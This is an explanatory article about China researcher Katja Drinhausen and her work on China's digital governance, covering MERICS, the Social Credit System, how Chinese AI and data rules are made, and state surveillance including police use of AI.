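# Katja Drinhausen on China's AI rules and digital governance

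## Who Katja Drinhausen is and how China makes digital rules

Katja Drinhausen is a China researcher who heads the "Politics and Society" program at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin. She studies how China's party-state, in which the Chinese Communist Party directs state institutions, uses law and data to govern. Much of her work concerns the Social Credit System, a set of official databases that record whether companies, people and public bodies obey the law, along with related blacklists and rewards. She has also written about state surveillance, online government and Chinese reactions to ChatGPT, nearly always with co-authors.

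MERICS's *Digital China* page lists the legal system, social credit and human rights as Drinhausen's fields, and artificial intelligence as a field of her colleagues Rebecca Arcesati and Wendy Chang. She came to the subject through law, and a MERICS text on Chinese AI is more likely to be by Arcesati or Chang.

### Career

Drinhausen studied Sinology, the study of Chinese language and culture, at the universities of Leipzig and Erlangen-Nuremberg. She then took a master's degree in international law at the China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing, where, according to MERICS's profile *Katja Drinhausen*, she focused on Chinese and international public law. That training is relevant because much of her later work depends on what a Chinese text requires people to do. In Beijing she also worked as a researcher and project manager for the Hanns Seidel Foundation, a German political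 foundation close to Bavaria's Christian Social Union, and followed Chinese law, governance and civil society.

Drinhausen left China for good in 2018, after twelve years there. In *Katja Drinhausen* (2022), a profile by the German news service Table.Media, she said that the room for debate had kept shrinking since Xi Jinping took office. In the late 2000s, she had seen discussion on the Chinese internet grow rapidly.

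Drinhausen was a senior analyst at MERICS before she became a head of program there. Her program was called "Public Policy and Society" when MERICS released the podcast *China's domestic debates, with Kristin Shi-Kupfer and Katja Drinhausen*. It is now called "Politics and Society", and she still headed it in November 2026.

### MERICS, its money and the Chinese sanctions

Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, set up MERICS in 2013 (Stiftung Mercator, 2024). It remains the sole shareholder and was the only funder until 2018. MERICS began to look for co-funding in 2019, and the German government later began to contribute (Stiftung Mercator, 2024).

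MERICS has a small budget, just under €4 million for 2024 according to its *Transparency* page. Stiftung Mercator provided 52.6 percent of that, and the German government decided the same year to add €500,000 annually. About €240,000 more came from 56 member organizations, 24 of them private, which get privileged access to the institute's expertise in return. For 2025, the institute's entry in the German Bundestag's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), shows about €2.1 million from the foundation and up to €470,000 from the German Foreign Office. Smaller sums came from the German research ministry, the British Foreign Office and the European Commission.

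The same entry names Drinhausen among six people who represent the institute's interests to politicians. This role is probably minor. MERICS says they pass research findings to ministries and members of parliament, declares no work on any specific bill, and puts the staff time at zero full-time posts.

Still, the institute is close to the governments it advises. The head of the German Foreign Office's Asia-Pacific division sits on its advisory board. MERICS's *Governance* page lists rules meant to keep the research independent: the institute keeps sole editorial control, refuses money intended to influence findings, and rejects arrangements that would hinder it from sharing results freely. One of the two projects under the British grant is slightly at odds with the last rule, because the register describes the project as internal and confidential.

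MERICS probably picks questions that European governments care about. It is harder to tell whether its funding also influences its conclusions, and the best way to judge is to read its work. Drinhausen's 2021 report on social credit, written with Vincent Brussee, disputes the popular Western story that every Chinese citizen has a single score, which an author trying to make China look bad would be unlikely to do.

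The Chinese government takes a harsher view of the institute. On March 22, 2021, the European Union sanctioned Chinese officials over human rights abuses in Xinjiang, the northwestern region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The Chinese Foreign Ministry (2021) responded the same day by sanctioning ten people and four institutions in Europe, including MERICS, and accused them of spreading "lies and disinformation". MERICS regretted the decision and rejected the allegations. According to MERICS's list of her publications, Drinhausen had written about two of the most sensitive subjects the year before, in an article on repression in Xinjiang for the German broadcaster ntv and a comment on Hong Kong with Thomas des Garets Geddes. The ministry's announcement does not tie the sanctions to any particular publication.

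The ministry's sanctions barred the listed individuals and their families from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, and restricted them and institutions associated with them from doing business with China. The ministry did not say whether the entry ban also covers employees of a listed institute. That uncertainty is probably enough to discourage travel and interviews, since a researcher might be turned away at the border and a Chinese scholar or official has to consider the possible consequences of talking to MERICS. Within days, directors of other European institutes objected in a letter, SWP's *Statement by European Research Institute Directors*, that Beijing had sanctioned not only officials and politicians but also institutions central to European research on China.

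China lifted some of the sanctions in April 2025. The European Parliament's *China lifts sanctions against MEPs* covers only the parliament's members and committees. Table.Media's *Foreign policy* (2025) reported on May 1 that MERICS was still under sanctions.

Drinhausen's research therefore relies heavily on what Chinese authorities, experts and internet users write. Anyone who reads Chinese can check her evidence. But a regulator who phones a company and tells it to take something down leaves no document, and a county office may not use a rule that looks strict on paper. Both are hard to see for someone working from Berlin.

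### How she works

Her main method is to read large numbers of Chinese laws, plans, official notices, and the lists that agencies publish of companies and people they have punished. A single document can easily mislead. Officials in Beijing like to announce grand systems, and an outsider who reads only the announcement will think the system exists. Provinces and cities then write and test their own versions, and an outsider who reads only about one town's ambitious version will think the whole country works that way. Drinhausen compares the central text with local practice to see how far they differ, and in the case of social credit they differed widely.

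She also follows what Chinese people argue about among themselves. With Kristin Shi-Kupfer, a professor at Trier University, she led the research for China Spektrum, a joint project of MERICS and the university's China Institute. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation for Freedom, which is close to Germany's liberal Free Democrats, funds it. Trier University's *China Spectrum* describes the project's purpose as giving outsiders insight into the positions of Chinese intellectuals and experts on controversial topics. The researchers collect what experts and ordinary internet users write about a question and compare it with the official position, noting where the two agree and differ.

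*Debates beyond the party line* introduced the MERICS series. The first report covered Russia's war in Ukraine and what the state owes individuals in a crisis. It also followed a dispute over whether China was regulating its technology companies too heavily, which began when the journalist Wu Xiaobo criticized the country's anti-monopoly law. Later reports by Drinhausen, Shi-Kupfer and Sophie Reiß covered topics ranging from the digital yuan to young people's search for state jobs, and one from June 2023 discussed ChatGPT.

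A more recent example is *The end of globalization as we know it*, a comment by Drinhausen and Christina Sadeler on MERICS's *China Debates* page, dated August 1, 2025. It examines how Chinese experts and "netizens" (internet users) debate the trade war with the United States. Looking at both groups together is typical of the approach, since a professor of economics and an angry commenter may back the same government for different reasons.

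In October 2025, for example, China announced stricter controls on exports of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, and the US government responded with a 100 percent tariff increase. China Spektrum (2025) covered the reaction on the microblogging site Weibo and the question-and-answer site Zhihu, where some users called the United States a "paper tiger", Mao Zedong's phrase for an enemy who looks fierce but is weak.

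Such posts are limited evidence of what people in China think, because censors remove some opinions before a researcher in Germany can see them, and users who expect censorship keep others to themselves. In November 2025, MERICS published a China Spektrum report by four researchers other than Drinhausen, which mentions a leaked directive that put internet regulators on alert before a military parade in Beijing. The project can therefore show that a view exists in China and that the authorities tolerate it, at least for a while, but not how many people hold it. A lack of posts on a subject is even weaker evidence of public opinion.

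### What binds whom

Reading many Chinese documents is useful only if the reader knows which ones are binding. News reports often call all of them "laws" or "new rules", although some have no legal force. Generative AI is a good example because it has been covered in nearly every type of document.

Digital rules usually start with a plan in which the Party's Central Committee, often together with the State Council (China's cabinet), sets goals for the coming years. In January 2021, for instance, the Central Committee issued a plan for building the rule of law that called for work on legislation for artificial intelligence, big data and cloud computing. Such plans don't legally bind companies, but officials' careers depend on carrying them out. They are therefore a good guide to what regulators will do next, though a poor one to what is already illegal.

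Laws in the strict sense come from the National People's Congress, the national legislature, or much more often from its Standing Committee, a smaller body that meets every couple of months. Three of these laws are the basis for most of China's digital regulation: the Cybersecurity Law of 2016, and the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both of 2021. They bind companies, citizens and state agencies. They are broad and leave much of the detail to other bodies. The State Council fills in some of it with administrative regulations, which rank just below laws.

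Most of the rules a technology company deals with day to day are one level further down. Ministries and regulators issue them under names such as "measures" or "provisions". The Interim Measures of July 2023, which govern generative AI services offered to the public, are one example. "Interim" means that the authorities expect to revise the text, but companies must comply with it in the meantime.

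Measures are more limited than laws. Under China's Legislation Law, a ministry may not use them to create new duties for citizens or companies without a basis in a law or a State Council act. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, the only penalties a ministry can create itself are warnings, public criticism and modest fines. Heavier penalties need a statute, which is why the Interim Measures refer to the three big laws for punishment.

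Before issuing measures, a regulator normally publishes a draft and gives the public about a month to comment. The draft is not binding and can change a good deal. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI rules, for example, was stricter in several respects than the version that took effect that August. Foreign coverage tends to peak when the draft appears, so people abroad sometimes still cite duties that never became law.

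The last type of rule is the technical standard. Standards set out how engineers can meet duties that the measures state only in general terms, for example how to test a chatbot's answers. A code beginning with GB marks a mandatory national standard, and GB/T a recommended one. But a company has little freedom to ignore a recommended standard if officials use it as the checklist for deciding whether a product may go on the market.

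### The Cyberspace Administration of China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet authority, is responsible for most of these texts. It leads on the rules for algorithms and generative AI but often issues them jointly with other agencies, as it did with the Interim Measures, which six others signed. It also orders platforms to remove content, reviews companies for risks to data and national security, and keeps the registers where providers of certain algorithms and chatbots must list their products.

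The CAC is a single office with two names. It is a state regulator that issues measures, and it is also the working office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs. The people who write the rules for chatbots therefore also carry out the Party's policy on what may appear online, so the regulator can't usefully be separated from the Party.

The CAC's treatment of Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, illustrates its reach. It opened a cybersecurity review of Didi in July 2021, days after the company listed its shares in New York, and had Didi's app pulled from Chinese app stores. A year later it fined the company 8.026 billion yuan, then about $1.2 billion. It relied on the three laws to impose a penalty of that size.

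Agencies other than the CAC also run parts of China's digital governance. The Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, has its own surveillance systems. The central bank and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, lead on social credit.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In English, "safety" roughly means protection from accidents and harm to users, while "security" means protection from attackers and enemies. A translator has to choose one, and the choice can make the same document sound like it is about consumer protection or state control.

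China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical document in February 2024 with the *anquan* requirements for generative AI services, which some translators call "basic safety requirements" and others "basic security requirements". An appendix lists 31 risks that providers have to guard against. They include discrimination by sex or age, and inaccurate content in services where errors do damage, such as medical advice. Any Western safety team would recognize these risks, but the list opens with content that violates "core socialist values". The first entries under that heading include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and damaging the nation's image. The document uses the same word, *anquan*, whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or produces forbidden political content.

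## The Social Credit System: what the 2021 report found

China has no single citizen score, despite the popular Western story, and *China's Social Credit System in 2021* (Drinhausen and Brussee, 2021) found no plan to create one. The report describes a large, untidy collection of files and blacklists (official public lists of serious offenders), mostly about companies, that officials use to enforce existing laws. MERICS published the report in March 2021 and updated it in May 2022.

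The system has its roots in bank lending. In the early 1990s, many people and small businesses in the Chinese countryside had no documented financial history, and officials wanted credit ratings so that banks could lend to them. The goal grew over time. Food scandals and pollution were common, and a company caught in one province could often move to the next and start again. In 2014 the State Council issued a plan to tackle such problems by 2020 under the name of "credit". In some Chinese documents that word means the ability to repay a loan, and in others it means obeying the law or being honest.

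### What the authors examined

Drinhausen and Brussee built a database of 1,456 documents that national and provincial authorities published between 2003 and 2020, and added about 1,000 from selected cities. They counted how often the documents mention each group. Companies accounted for 73.3 percent of the mentions, government bodies for 13.3 percent and individuals for 10.3 percent. Social organizations, including foreign NGOs with offices in China, made up the rest. Communist Party organizations are exempt from the system.

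A count like this shows whom officials write rules about, which may differ from whom they punish. The report therefore also uses blacklist data collected from 28 "model cities", which the central government chose in 2018 and 2019 to test the system for the rest of the country. The data is uneven, and some cities posted their spreadsheets as news items or images. But the system should work best in the model cities, so any weakness there is probably worse elsewhere. The British Foreign Office supported the research with a grant.

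### One company's path through the system

Suppose a food company sells contaminated meat. Agencies across the country already identify the company by an 18-digit number. That number is linked to a credit file containing basic facts, such as the founding date and legal representative, along with permits, past penalties and any irregularities or listings. The government website Credit China publishes a version of this file.

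When an inspector finds the meat, the food regulator fines the company, and the fine goes into the company's file. Up to this point, the process is ordinary law enforcement with a public record. A minor offense may have no further consequences, but several can count as a major one.

The regulator then decides whether to blacklist the company. Guidance from 2020 narrowed the grounds for this. The company must have seriously broken the law and also endangered health and safety, disrupted the market or failed in a national defense duty. Contaminated meat would probably qualify.

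Once the company is on the list, agencies that had no part in the case restrict it too, under agreements they have signed with one another. In *From Datafication to Data State*, Cheung and Chen, two legal scholars at the University of Hong Kong, report more than fifty such national agreements by October 2020. The slogan behind these joint penalties is "Once proven untrustworthy, restrictions should apply everywhere". The company may lose access to subsidies and government contracts, or find it harder to raise money. In *Untrustworthy*, Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar at Yale, gives the example of a blacklisting for tainted food that affects an application to run a securities trading business. Daum notes that milder ratings affect a company only within its own industry.

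Some entries in a company's file expire automatically. After a serious offense, however, the company must apply for "credit repair", the removal of the negative record, or it can stay on a list indefinitely. The authority that listed the company also decides on its application. Credit China then has three working days to remove the entry, according to the Yinchuan government's summary of the official blacklists, *严重失信主体名单汇总*.

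### Who else pays

The penalties can also apply to the company's legal representative and the employees directly responsible for the offense. Otherwise, an owner could avoid them by closing the company and opening another. Foreigners living in China have occasionally ended up on lists this way.

Some penalties affect people who did nothing wrong. Cheung and Chen cite an agreement, led by China's Supreme People's Court, that bars the children of people who ignore court judgments from expensive private schools. Officials say this stops debtors from spending money they owe to others. Drinhausen and Brussee found that some public schools also refused places to debtors' children, though the rules did not require it.

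In the report's most striking example of a disproportionate penalty, Drinhausen and Brussee write that a company that failed to pay a fine of about 600 yuan, then roughly $85, ended up on the same blacklist as firms that had defaulted on loans of billions. But the headline of the Chinese article they cite is about people whom a Wuhan court had barred from leaving the country over 593.55 yuan, so the debtor may have been a person and the debt may not have been a fine.

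Either way, the penalty looks disproportionate to a debt of 600 yuan. The courts' list is meant for people who can pay but refuse, or who hide assets and obstruct enforcement. Its penalties are supposed to force payment, and someone who owes 600 yuan can end them by paying a small sum. The size of the debt would therefore matter little if debtors knew they were listed and could get off the list quickly. But in a *China Youth Daily* survey that the report cites, 83.9 percent of respondents were afraid of being blacklisted without knowing it. A travel ban can also easily make someone lose a job worth far more than 600 yuan, and the list can't account for such differences because it records only whether someone is on it.

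### Many lists, few people on them

The report counts 47 institutions involved in shaping the system. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and the central bank lead, but ministries and local governments add their own rules, which can differ greatly. In Jiangsu province, a company's environmental rating starts at 9 on a scale of 0 to 12, and a warning lowers it by one point for six months. In Wuhan, the rating starts at 100 on a scale of 0 to 100, and warnings do not lower it. The city of Ningbo lets its environmental department blacklist a company for any violation that the department "believes" should count.

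Blacklists affect a small share of people and companies, despite the number of lists. In the 28 model cities, Drinhausen and Brussee found just over 700,000 blacklisted people and companies, or 0.5 percent of the cities' combined population. The percentage is rough because the count includes companies but the population doesn't. Between 70 and 90 percent of the listings were for failing to obey a court judgment despite having the means to do so. Drinhausen and Brussee estimate that, nationally, blacklists affect 1 to 2 percent of companies and 0.15 to 0.3 percent of citizens in a year, which is still 2 to 4 million people in a country of 1.4 billion.

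Agencies also share much less information than the slogan about restrictions everywhere implies. According to the consultancy Trivium China, only 10 to 25 percent of the records on various blacklists run by sector regulators reached the central social credit databases. Drinhausen and Brussee themselves found a foreign company whose serious offense appeared on one official platform but not on another. Such gaps benefit offenders, but they mean honest companies have to check several lists for mistakes.

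Several cities do give residents a score. These schemes and Sesame Credit, a private rating run by the technology company Alibaba, probably did much to create the story of a national score. The report likens the city scores to airline loyalty programs because joining is voluntary and a good score earns small benefits. Few residents had joined. In Xiamen, 210,059 people had activated an account, about 5 percent of residents. Wuhu had 60,000, or 1.5 percent, and Hangzhou, where Alibaba is based, had 1,872,316, or 15 percent. Even fewer used the accounts regularly.

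The report probably goes too far in calling participation "fully voluntary" everywhere. Six months later, co-author Brussee's solo article *China's social credit system is actually quite boring* described volunteers in the city of Rongcheng who watched their neighbors. Residents there could lose points for quarreling or for not clearing snow. Cheung and Chen add that Rongcheng also treated improper conduct while petitioning the government as a breach of trust. Central authorities have since said that cities should not use scores to punish citizens. Rongcheng looks like an exception, but its scheme is real and closer to the popular story than anything in Xiamen.

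### Why officials still make the decisions

The report found little big data or AI in the Social Credit System, although Chinese planners like to talk about both. Officials often worked with Excel sheets and the messaging app WeChat. Many model cities each claimed to have collected more than a billion pieces of information, but most of it was of poor quality or unrelated to credit. The report estimated that five of the cities held between 0.03 (Weihai) and 1.94 (Rongcheng) pieces of real credit data per resident. Weihai had decided to leave jaywalking and parking fees out of its scores, and Suzhou never carried out a plan to penalize video gamers.

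Drinhausen and Brussee expected people to keep making the decisions, partly because the data was so poor and partly because the central government seemed wary of automation. They cited Article 41 of the Administrative Penalties Law, which China revised in January 2021. The article requires an agency to review recordings from electronic monitoring equipment, such as traffic cameras, before using them to punish someone. They took this as a sign that automation was "not the way forward" for social credit.

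Article 41 is weak support for that conclusion because it governs how an agency establishes that someone broke a rule. It doesn't stop a computer from passing a name on a blacklist to forty other agencies. The spreadsheets are better evidence for the report's forecast, but they only show what officials could do in 2020, not what they would do with better data.

The system was open to abuse even when people made the decisions. In Inner Mongolia, officials threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of school in protest against compulsory teaching in Mandarin. In Anqing, one of the model cities, the authorities blacklisted a resident for "causing panic" with a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid-19 patient. Neither case needed an algorithm, because vague rules and a powerful penalty already let local officials act against people who had embarrassed the government.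 Objections also came from within China, where media criticized several pandemic blacklistings as arbitrary and unrelated to credit.

The report also points out that the system enforces all Chinese laws, including repressive ones. Better procedure wouldn't solve this problem, because an official who blacklists someone for breaking a censorship rule may be following the law exactly.

### A harsher reading and a similar one

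Cheung and Chen see more danger in the same system. They warn that it could help turn China into a "data state", in which the government can use data to monitor, evaluate and control people so thoroughly that they have little room to defend their autonomy. Their study covers how the system treats citizens but not how it assesses companies, which partly explains the difference in tone.

Cheung and Chen mainly argue that blacklists change how agencies decide on penalties. Normally an agency looks at what someone did and picks a penalty that fits. Under joint punishment, the first agency labels the person "trust-breaking", and the others act on that label without investigating the facts again or considering how serious the offense was. Cheung and Chen call these penalties semi-automated because a computer matches names against the lists. Very different offenses can then lead to the same penalty.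 For example, people who refuse to pay their debts are banned from high-speed trains, and so are people caught smoking on one.

This is mostly compatible with the report's account of a manual system, because the two mostly describe different steps. An official decides who goes on a list, and a computer can then help spread the consequences. They disagree more about how well the spreading works. Cheung and Chen write that the platforms have "significantly bridged data silos", while the report's figure of 10 to 25 percent suggests that many records never arrive. The answer probably depends on the list. Drinhausen and Brussee say that the courts' list of people who ignore judgments works well, and it accounts for most blacklistings. Cheung and Chen's description therefore fits the typical case better than the report's picture of general disorder would suggest. Their larger warning depends on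 China connecting systems that were still badly connected in 2020.

Daum's reading is much closer to the report's. He divides social credit into financial credit reporting, blacklists that enforce laws, and moral education, and he found no national plan for a score either. In *Far From a Panopticon, Social Credit Focuses on Legal Violations* (2021), published seven months after the report, he described the system as an extension of the law and pointed to draft rules that require a legal basis for every penalty. In his earlier essay, he asked whether the real concern is the enforcement or the unjust laws behind it, such as limits on speech.

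Cheung and Chen make a good case that social credit does more than enforce laws. When an agency punishes a company for an offense outside the agency's field, it adds to the law, even if an agreement allows the punishment. Chinese scholars they cite say some of the joint penalties also conflict with existing laws. Drinhausen and Brussee are right that the system creates few new duties, but it adds consequences for breaking existing ones, which may matter more to someone on a blacklist.

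### How the forecasts held up

The 2021 report correctly predicted that a national Social Credit Law would take years. The NDRC had circulated a first draft inside the government in December 2020, and it published a draft for comment on November 14, 2022 (European Chamber, *Call for Comments on Social Credit System Construction Law*, 2022). *What’s new about China’s new (draft) social credit law?* (Trauth-Goik and Sel, 2022) found that the drafters had largely compiled it from existing rules and had given it few unifying principles. In January 2026, NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed the bill as not enacted. The national legislature's plan for the year, the NPCSC's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), does not include it, even among the bills in early preparation.

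The system has grown through policy documents, as the report expected. On March 31, 2025, the Party and the State Council issued a 23-measure guideline calling for unified rules for all types of entities, according to the government website gov.cn. Interesse, in *China’s Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*, reports that the guideline extends blacklists in real estate, internet services, human resources and energy. Blacklisted companies can lose access to government funds, tax incentives and the securities market. In November 2025, the NDRC issued new measures on credit repair, effective April 1, 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China*.

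The report's 2021 finding that companies had no unified credit score is now out of date, or soon will be. In March 2026 the State Council issued the *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026), under which the NDRC assesses a company's overall record and regulators rate it within their industries. The results should normally be a grade from A to D, renewed at least once a year. A company with a D overall can't get an A in its industry. The plan also encourages banks to use the grades when they set interest rates, and online platforms to send more traffic to companies with good records.

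This is much closer to a single company score than anything the report found, although each industry can still decide how much weight the overall grade carries. It also casts doubt on the forecast that decisions would stay manual. Officials can investigate a case of contaminated meat by hand, but they will probably need software to grade millions of companies every year.

The report's forecast of lasting fragmentation has held up so far. The 2026 plan orders regulators to clear up unauthorized local company ratings by the end of the year, which suggests that the earlier guidelines did not work. More than forty authorities and organizations besides the lead agencies still help shape the rules for companies, according to CMS. The plan forbids local governments from using ratings to protect local businesses and lets companies appeal. The success of both rules will depend on the local officials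 who made the system so uneven.

None of these later documents introduces a national score for citizens, so the report's best-known finding still stands.

### What this means for Europe's ban on social scoring

The European Union's AI Act has banned "social scoring" with AI since February 2025. The European Commission proposed the law seven weeks after the MERICS report appeared, and Drinhausen and Brussee do not discuss the ban in their report.

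The ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over time by their social behavior or personal characteristics. It applies if the resulting score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated area of life, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. Joint penalties fit both conditions fairly well. A debtor who can't send a child to a private school suffers in an unrelated area, and a travel ban over 600 yuan seems disproportionate.

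Even so, most of what the report found would probably fall outside the ban. The A to D grades apply to companies, and the ban protects people. A court clerk who puts a debtor on a list isn't using an AI system, and neither is a city that adds up points from a fixed table. European governments that wanted to copy the blacklists would run into other laws, such as those on data protection and fundamental rights, but the ban on social scoring might not stop them.

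The ban therefore protects people better against the AI scoring in popular accounts of China than against the system Drinhausen and Brussee documented. It is still useful, because a European welfare office or company could build the kind of AI score that China never introduced nationally. Daum warned before the ban existed that if people picture China as a country under an all-seeing algorithm, anything milder at home starts to look acceptable. A blacklist shared in a spreadsheet looks very mild by comparison, but such lists have kept people in China off trains.

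## State data, online government and surveillance

The Social Credit System is one part of a much larger Chinese effort to govern with data. Katja Drinhausen and John Lee described that effort in *The CCP in 2021*, a chapter of a June 2021 MERICS paper for the Communist Party's hundredth anniversary. They argued that the party-state uses digital technology both to win support by providing better services and to find and contain anything that might threaten its rule. Drinhausen also discussed both purposes in a MERICS podcast, *Katja Drinhausen on the CCP and digitalization*. The rest of the chapter is mostly about China's attempt to depend less on foreign chips and other core technologies.

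### One set of data, two uses

Drinhausen and Lee describe at length the services that China's online government already provides. By 2021 China had issued a digital social security card to more than 460 million people. The card makes benefits easier to claim in another region, which matters a great deal to the country's more than 200 million internal migrants. In the city of Fuzhou, residents can use one app to buy transport tickets, pay for a doctor's visit or start a business. The government aims to require no more than one visit in person for any service, which saves a lot of time when the office is far away.

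All of this depends on reliably identifying people. A digital ID or a face scan lets a migrant worker deal with a government office from a phone. Passengers on trains and long-distance buses also have to register under their real names and show identification, which helps the police find fugitives and makes it possible to keep blacklisted debtors off high-speed trains.

Since late 2019, the government has been building linked public databases under the label "internet + monitoring". They collect information on the behavior of companies, organizations, individuals and public bodies, and social credit files are the best-known example. Officials hope that pooling data will help them predict risks, from pollution to political unrest, and decide who should get a license or support. Cameras also supply data, and by 2021 they covered most public spaces, including buses, schools, bars and places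 of worship.

Drinhausen and Lee give stronger evidence that the party-state has both purposes than that it uses the same dataset for both. For example, they don't cite a case of the police using social security card records. ASPI, an Australian think tank that the country's defense department partly funds, provides better evidence in *The Party's AI* (2025). The report describes the "City Brain" of Shanghai's Pudong district, a control center that tracks 150 indicators, such as emergency calls, park visits and waste disposal violations. A Shanghai news outlet reported in 2019 that the center shared more than 8,000 video channels with the police.

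One town in Pudong ordered camera software to detect illegally parked cars and raise an alarm when a crowd gathered. The order didn't specify which crowds. A town that buys such a system for its traffic problems can also use it to watch for protests.

### The extreme case in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to assess members of ethnic and religious minorities. Drinhausen and Lee cite research by Human Rights Watch, which reverse-engineered the app officials use to connect to the platform to see what tasks it assigned them.

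Officials and other public employees enter much of the information through apps. SecurityWeek lists other sources, including facial recognition cameras, police checkpoints, bank records, home visits and "wifi sniffers" that pick up nearby devices. According to Human Rights Watch's *How Mass Surveillance Works in Xinjiang* (2019), the platform also tracks people's phones and vehicles and their use of electricity and gas stations.

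Most of what the app flags is legal. It singles out 36 types of people, including people who have stopped using smartphones, who don't socialize with their neighbors, or who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Officials treat WhatsApp and 50 other internet tools as suspicious.

If someone buys gasoline for a relative's car, the system detects that the buyer isn't the registered owner, and the app alerts a nearby official. The official looks into it, picks a reason from a drop-down menu and decides whether the police should investigate further. The platform also lists people for officials to consider detaining. Detainees have no right to a lawyer, and Human Rights Watch reports that some are tortured.

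People can still face restrictions after they are released from detention. One man told Human Rights Watch that after his release he set off an alarm by walking into a mall, and the police took him to a station. When he protested that they had released him because he was innocent, they told him to stay away from public places.

According to Drinhausen and Lee, this technology contributed to the detention of more than a million people outside the legal system since 2016. "Contributed" is probably the right word, because the app is strong evidence of what the authorities wanted officials to look for, but not of how many people were sent to camps because of each kind of alert. ASPI adds that early versions of the platform wrongly labeled some people as high risk, and that the police had orders to follow it without question. Leaving the final decision to an official gives people little protection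 if the official isn't allowed to disagree with the platform.

### Police, officials and neighborhood workers

Surveillance elsewhere in China also needed a lot of staff. Drinhausen and Lee wrote that automation was often fairly low, especially in systems that local governments had partly built themselves. Police officers, party officials and neighborhood workers entered information into apps, looked for risks and tried to settle problems before they turned into protests. Citizens were asked to use other apps to report suspicious behavior or an "incorrect" understanding of Party history.

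The chapter cites ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), which analyzed about 76,000 government procurement notices and related documents and found that coordination between all the cameras and other equipment was "partial at best". Procurement notices probably make such systems look better than they are, because they describe what an office wanted to buy.

But a system that relies on people can still be effective. During the 2022 protests against Covid-19 lockdowns, technology helped the authorities track down even protesters who had covered their faces and never spoken to a police officer, according to ASPI. Officials then visited them at home and warned them not to protest again.

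The protests also make one of the chapter's judgments look dated. Drinhausen and Lee wrote that China's success against Covid-19 had made widespread surveillance more legitimate at home. That may well have been true in June 2021, but probably less so after another year and a half of lockdowns.

### What AI has changed since 2021

The point about low automation is also out of date, because AI now does much of the monitoring. Olcott (2026), in *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, reviewed 12 police and local government tenders for the *Financial Times* and interviewed people in the industry. Officers using older systems needed a matching picture to search footage automatically, but the latest products from Hikvision, China's largest maker of surveillance cameras, let them type a description such as "a woman wearing a red hat". Newer cameras also send alerts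 about crowds, trespassers, or someone lingering by a bridge who may be suicidal.

This removes one of the main limits of the 2021 system, which was that an officer can watch only so many screens. Cameras were therefore most useful after a crime or against someone the police already suspected. Software can check all the footage all the time. In 2024 the public security minister, Wang Xiaohong, told police forces to upgrade their equipment and move toward predictive policing, after several years of rising street violence.

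Police forces have also adopted large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. Many local bureaus announced in 2025 that they were using DeepSeek, a Chinese model. ASPI reports that one county in Gansu province said its system could analyze the movements of suspects and the features of vehicles. In Yunnan province, according to the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, the police use DeepSeek to predict safety risks from past incidents, population flows and the location of important sites. For more routine work, the school describes models that check case files for missing evidence, and Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* mentions help with writing reports.

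Official guidelines translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also encourage agencies to use large AI models to assist their staff and improve services for the public. But services and policing could become even harder to separate. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes proposals from Chinese institutions to combine camera footage, social media posts and reports from social services in AI models for predictive policing. A family that asked a social worker for help might then look riskier to the police. If built, such a system would be the clearest example yet of the dual use that Drinhausen and Lee described.

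Many claims about police AI deserve some suspicion. Zhang (2026) reported in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* that companies at a Beijing police expo in June 2026 advertised cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". ASPI warns that both vendors and officials have reasons to exaggerate.

Predicting dissent is also much harder than finding a red hat. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, points out that people who are afraid of the state hide what they think, so an AI system learns from their evasions. More cameras won't fix this and may make people hide more.

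AI hasn't fixed the poor coordination of 2021 either. Rinaldi and Mei (2026) call AI a workaround in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study for the American think tank RAND. They say Xi Jinping has centralized authority over internal security but hasn't unified the fragmented bureaucracy that does the work. AI platforms are meant to give the central government a better view of that work, but Rinaldi and Mei warn that the platforms may also create new weaknesses.

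### Is heavy spending a sign of fear?

Drinhausen and Lee argue that China's spending on control casts doubt on its leaders' claim that their system is orderly and superior to a chaotic West. They think the surveillance network reflects the party-state's fear of what would happen if it couldn't control people. They cite an estimate that China spent about $6.6 billion on censorship in 2020, and argue that public money could instead go toward the causes of discontent, such as inequality, rising living costs and gaps in welfare. Nis Grünberg's introduction to the full MERICS paper, *The CCP's Next Century* (Drinhausen, Huotari and colleagues, 2021), is harsher, describing a security apparatus "desperately trying to extinguish any threat to stability".

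This is a good reply to the official story. A government that was sure of people's loyalty would have little reason to put cameras in places of worship. But the amount the government spends is weak evidence of how afraid it is. The censorship estimate comes to less than $5 per person a year, which a confident government could easily afford. The spending could equally reflect capacity, since many governments would like this much control but couldn't build the system however much they spent.

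More recent figures make spending look like an even worse measure. Analysts put the cost of the first generation of surveillance equipment, from the mid-2010s, at 300 billion yuan. The tenders that Olcott reviewed ranged from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district. One town in Sichuan budgeted 900,000 yuan for 175 cameras with analysis software, or around 5,100 yuan each. Many places are adding AI to the equipment they already have, and some can't pay their existing bills. Hikvision pulled out of five contracts in Xinjiang in 2024, which a person with knowledge of the matter blamed on payment problems.

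Beijing seems to have become more worried about public violence, and the police have gained new abilities, but the upgrades cost much less than the original network. A budget like this mostly reflects the price of the technology and what a local government can afford.

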